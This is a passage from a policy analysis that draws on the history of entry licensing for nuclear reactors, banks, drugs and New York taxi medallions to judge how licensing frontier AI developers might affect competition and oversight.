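The reactors did run better after the sales. Davis and Wolfram associate deregulation and consolidation with a 10 percent gain in operating performance, mostly from shorter shutdowns. They also find fewer emergency shutdowns, though that could be chance. They conclude that consolidation itself explains very little of the efficiency gain, so competition seems to have mattered more than size. The NRC also saw a danger in consolidation, because a company that runs many plants by the same procedures can repeat one mistake at all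 of them. Here again the risks are not independent, and having few operators can make that problem worse.

### New reactor companies

Licensing has not kept new reactor designers out in the 2020s, but it has been very expensive for some of them. NuScale, Kairos Power, TerraPower, X-energy and Oklo have sought NRC approvals for new types of reactor. The NRC rejected Oklo's first application in January 2022 because it contained too little information, but allowed the company to reapply. It approved a test reactor for Kairos at the end of 2023.

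NuScale says preparing the application for its first design cost over $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about as much on training Grok 4, so a licence this demanding would be a serious barrier even to a rich AI developer. It would cost far more than the $2 million to $10 million a year assumed earlier for compliance with current AI rules. But rising costs ended NuScale's first planned power plant, in Idaho, in 2023, after the NRC had certified the design.

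Until 2024, American law barred foreign companies from owning or controlling a power reactor in the United States. UniStar, a joint venture between the American company Constellation and France's EDF, planned to build a fleet of reactors there, but in 2010 Constellation sold its half to EDF. The World Nuclear Association notes that UniStar, now wholly foreign-owned, could not build any reactor in the United States until an American company held a majority. A rule about who may apply can therefore exclude a company whose money and technology might have let it meet high safety standards. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lifted the ban for companies from India and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, provided the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds no harm to security or safety.

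### Banking

A new bank needs a charter from a state or the federal government, and approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to take insured deposits. Regulators examine its managers, business plan and capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) gives a median state requirement of $1.5 million in capital and $3,000 in fees, though New York may require more than $30 million in capital for a bank in New York City. These amounts are small compared with the cost of a reactor or a frontier AI model.

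The number of banks stayed high for half a century under this system and then fell by almost three quarters:

| Year | Insured commercial banks (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1934 | 14,100 |
| 1960 | 13,100 |
| 1984 | 14,500 |
| 2000 | 8,300 |
| 2013 | 5,900 |
| 2025 | 3,900 |

Licensing did restrict entry into banking during the stable decades. After thousands of banks failed in the Depression, the Banking Act of 1935 required federal regulators to consider whether a community needed another bank before insuring one. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in *Entry in Commercial Banking* (1965) that about twice as many new banks would have opened without such restrictions. Unlike a test of quality, a test of need can exclude a sound applicant, so it gives officials some power to limit the number of banks without setting a fixed cap.

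Yet the country had around 14,000 banks, because other laws limited how much banks could grow. Many states restricted the number of branches a bank could open, and some, including Illinois and Texas, long allowed none. Banks also faced tight limits on expanding into other states. A successful Chicago bank could not open offices across Illinois and take customers from small-town banks. Without these limits, larger rivals might have bought or driven out hundreds of the small banks that survived.

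States began to relax these limits in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1994 Congress passed the Riegle-Neal Act, which opened most of the country to interstate branching. Large banks then bought smaller ones. Between 1980 and 2005, more than 10,000 bank charters ended through acquisitions of banks that were not failing. Janicki and Prescott (2006), in *Changes in the size distribution of U.S. banks*, found that the ten largest banks held 21 percent of the industry's assets in 1960 and almost 60 percent in 2005. They attribute much of the change to deregulation.

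Lifting the limits may also have encouraged new banks. In Adams and Gramlich's statistical model, more banks opened after the Riegle-Neal Act than interest rates, population and incomes would predict. The model may not fully account for the strong economy of the late 1990s, so this is only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. Still, the number of firms entering an industry can rise while the total falls.

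### The disappearance of new banks after 2008

From 1976 to 2009, an average of more than 130 new banks opened each year. Adams and Gramlich counted only four in total from 2010 to 2015, excluding new subsidiaries of existing banks. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, found no new banks in 2012 and only one in 2013, the Bank of Bird-in-Hand in Pennsylvania.

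The lack of new banks did more to shrink the banking industry than bank failures did. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that the number of banks fell by more than 800, or 14 percent, between 2007 and 2013, even though banks closed or merged at about the same rate as before the crisis. The lack of new banks explains about two thirds of the decline, or more than 500 banks.

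One possible explanation is stricter regulation after the crisis. In 2009 the FDIC extended from three years to seven the period in which a new bank must follow its approved business plan, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added many new rules. The other is that interest rates fell almost to zero and the economy was weak, so a new bank would have struggled to make money under any rules.

McCord and colleagues stress that the collapse in new bank openings had no precedent in the previous 50 years. Those years included several recessions, and founders kept opening banks through all of them, which suggests that a weak economy does not fully explain the collapse.

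Adams and Gramlich tried to separate the two explanations. They looked at every American county in every year from 1976 to 2013, about 118,000 cases, and estimated how the chance of a new bank opening depended on interest rates, population, income and the rules in force. In about 97 percent of the cases no bank opened. They then used the estimates to ask what would have happened if only some conditions had changed:

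| Conditions | New banks in a year |
|---|---|
| Actual number in 2006 | 145 |
| Model's figure for 2006 | 136 |
| Economy and interest rates of 2013, nothing else changed | 34 |
| Economy and interest rates of 2006, plus whatever else changed from 2010 | 9 |

On these figures, the economy and interest rates would have cut the number of new banks by 75 percent without any new rules, and the other changes from 2010 onwards would have cut it by 94 percent on their own. The two cuts add up to more than 100 percent because either one would have put off most founders. Together they leave 25 percent of 6 percent of the original 136 new banks a year, or about two.

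Regulation alone could have caused anything from none of the fall to 93 percent of it, so quoting only the 75 percent can mislead readers into thinking the model attributes the remaining quarter to regulation. The model represents the new rules with a simple marker for every year from 2010, so its estimate cannot separate their effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, such as founders' greater fear of risk.

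Adams and Gramlich give other evidence that regulation was not the only cause. New banks have few old loans and keep much of their money in short-term deposits, so low interest rates hurt them more than established banks. Existing banks also expanded into new areas much less often, which the FDIC's rules for new banks cannot explain. Running costs, which should include the cost of compliance, did not visibly rise.

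Later evidence counts against the interest-rate explanation. Rates recovered somewhat before 2020 and passed 5 percent in 2023. Under the model, this should have led to many more new banks, but founders still opened only a handful in most years. Stricter supervision, or founders' expectation of it, now seems likely to have had a large and lasting effect. If so, a licence that tested applicants' quality, with no legal limit on the number of banks, almost stopped new banks from opening.

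But even a near-total halt to entry reduced the number of banks slowly. If an industry loses 4 percent of its firms each year and gains none, it takes 17 years for their number to halve. Similarly, if licensing kept every newcomer out of frontier AI, the number of developers would fall only as existing ones merged or gave up.

### Pharmaceuticals

A drug company needs permission for each new product, but no law limits how many companies can get it. A 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug works and to get FDA approval before selling it.

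Far fewer new drugs reached the market after 1962. The best-known attempt to find out why is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which counted new chemical entities, drugs based on a single chemical that nobody had sold before:

| Period | New chemical entities a year |
|---|---|
| 1951–1954 | 39 |
| 1955–1958 | 42 |
| 1959–1962 | 44 |
| 1963–1966 | 17 |
| 1967–1970 | 15 |

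Peltzman used the growth of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the new law. The prediction stayed close to the old level, so he attributed essentially all of the fall, from about 42 drugs a year to 16, to the law. He also concluded that patients lost more from the drugs that were never introduced than they gained from protection against useless ones.

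The study drew strong criticism, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal. A 1977 essay available from the Cato Institute describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that such research received from policymakers and experts. One objection is that a forecast based only on market size ignores the supply of scientific ideas. Chemists may have already made the easy discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s. Thalidomide could also have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a change in the law. A fall in the number of drugs also matters less if most of the missing ones were minor.

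In Peltzman's data, new products that combined existing drugs also fell by about two thirds, from 298 a year to 94. A shortage of ideas cannot easily explain this drop, because companies did not need new chemistry to make these products. The requirement to prove that each combination worked is a much more natural explanation.

British drug companies drew on the same science as American ones but faced looser rules in the 1960s. Over the decade, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell by a factor of about three in Britain and about six in the United States. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the stricter rules, those rules roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. This is a large effect, but smaller than the one Peltzman estimated.

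### How the drug rules affected small companies

The number of firms introducing new drugs fell along with the number of new drugs. In the United States, 51 firms launched at least one new chemical entity between 1957 and 1961, compared with 23 between 1967 and 1971. Some of that fall would happen even if every firm were affected equally, because when there are fewer new drugs, more firms launch none by chance.

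Small firms seem to have suffered more, however. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that the FDA's rules severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies, while the largest lost only a little. The largest firms also had fewer competitors as a result, and the sales they gained more than made up for their losses. This evidence comes closest, among the three industries, to what critics of AI licensing fear. It also shows that a licence can benefit established firms even if none of them asked for it.

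The number of drug companies later grew, although the law stayed in force. From the late 1970s, biotechnology start-ups such as Genentech used new methods to make drugs that the older companies could not. Venture capital paid for the early research, specialised contractors ran the trials, and large drug companies often paid for the most expensive stages in return for a share of the profits. A start-up could therefore enter without enough money to take a drug all the way through approval. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023, more than the yearly average of the 1950s, and small companies now begin the research behind more than half of new drugs.

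Many successful start-ups do not stay independent. In *Lessons from 60 Years of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2009), Bernard Munos counted 261 organisations that had won approval for at least one new drug since 1950. Of these, 105 still existed, 137 had disappeared through mergers and acquisitions, and 19 had closed. The cumulative count was therefore more than twice the number still in business. A cumulative count of AI developers above a compute threshold similarly includes some that have stopped training large models.

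Changing the approval rules for generic drugs has had a clearer effect than changing them for new drugs. A 1984 law let companies sell a generic copy of a drug after its patent expired if they showed that the copy was equivalent to the original, without repeating the large trials. Generics rose from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine tenths. A later reform made approval easier again, and *Peltzman Revisited* finds that significantly more generic manufacturers entered after 2017 and that consumers paid less. Approval requirements can evidently limit the number of sellers when the product is easy to make.

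### Taxi medallions

No quality licence in nuclear power, banking or pharmaceuticals controlled the number of firms or products nearly as exactly as New York's medallions, the licences for its yellow cabs, controlled the number of cabs. The city has limited that number since 1937. It settled at 11,787 after the Second World War and stayed there until 1996, while the city's economy grew much larger. By the mid-2010s it was still below 14,000.

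The resale price of a licence shows how much difference a limit on licences makes. If anyone qualified can get a licence for a modest fee, nobody will pay much more for an existing one. A taxi medallion gave its owner only the right to operate one cab, yet medallions sold for more than $1 million at the peak because buyers normally had to get one from an existing owner.

The prices paid for working reactors suggest that a licence to build one would have been worth little to most companies. In 1999, Entergy bought the 670-megawatt Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts for $14 million, plus $67 million for fuel. The World Nuclear Association calculates that this was $21 per kilowatt of capacity, excluding the fuel. Pilgrim would probably have sold for more if companies had been competing for scarce licences. In 2009, EDF paid $2,253 per kilowatt for its share of five other reactors. The two prices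 are not strictly comparable, because the plants differed and a buyer also took on the eventual cost of dismantling them. But even the 2009 price was far below the cost of building a new reactor, which was more than $13,000 per kilowatt at Vogtle.

The medallion limit covered only cars hailed in the street. The city did not cap the number of cars that passengers booked in advance. For decades the difference mattered because booking meant telephoning and waiting. After Uber arrived in 2011, passengers could book a car from the pavement in a few seconds. By August 2018, when the city stopped issuing most new licences for pre-booked cars, around 80,000 of them were working through apps, about six for every medallion.

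This happened without anyone breaking the law or repealing the limit, because technology turned a different legal category into a close substitute. The city eventually extended the limit to the substitute, but only seven years after the substitute appeared. A regulator concerned with critical attempts might not have that long to respond.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Mergers, construction costs and limits on expansion affected the number of banks and reactor operators more than the licences themselves did. This supports the view that cost is the main reason there are few frontier AI developers. But the lack of new banks after 2010 and the drug firms that stopped innovating in the 1960s are evidence that demanding standards can also keep firms out, especially small ones.

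The cost of a given AI training run keeps falling, whereas reactors have become more expensive to build since the 1960s, and so has the research needed for a new drug. A training run of 10^25 FLOP may cost about a fifth as much in 2030 as in 2026. The number of nuclear operators stayed small partly because no newcomer could wait a few years and build the same reactor for a fraction of the price. An AI newcomer can wait for the price to fall, although keeping up with the leaders still gets more expensive every year. A licence for frontier AI might therefore seem unnecessary at first, because cost already limits the number of developers. It might matter much more later, when more developers can afford to train systems that were once at the frontier.

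An AI model is much easier to copy than a reactor or a bank, because others can copy its weights or train a model on its outputs. Generic drugs are the nearest equivalent to these copies, but a generic manufacturer normally has to wait for a patent to expire, build or hire a factory that the FDA can inspect, and obtain its own approval. A developer that releases an open-weight model close to the frontier faces no similar wait. Licensing the original developer would do little to limit copies unless the law also covered the companies that made or used them, and other countries enforced it too.

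The strongest point in favour of an AI licence is that inspectors could watch the physical sites where the largest models are trained. The American nuclear regulator has only about 54 power plants to watch, and it keeps inspectors at each one. The largest training runs likewise need tens of thousands of chips in one or a few data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. By contrast, bank regulators oversee thousands of institutions, and New York's 80,000 app-based cars could be anywhere in the city.

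A government could use this advantage by licensing data centres as well as developers, since many developers rent their computing power. But the advantage applies only to the largest training runs, and it would fade as better methods let developers train equally dangerous models at much smaller sites, whereas large reactors cannot shrink in that way.
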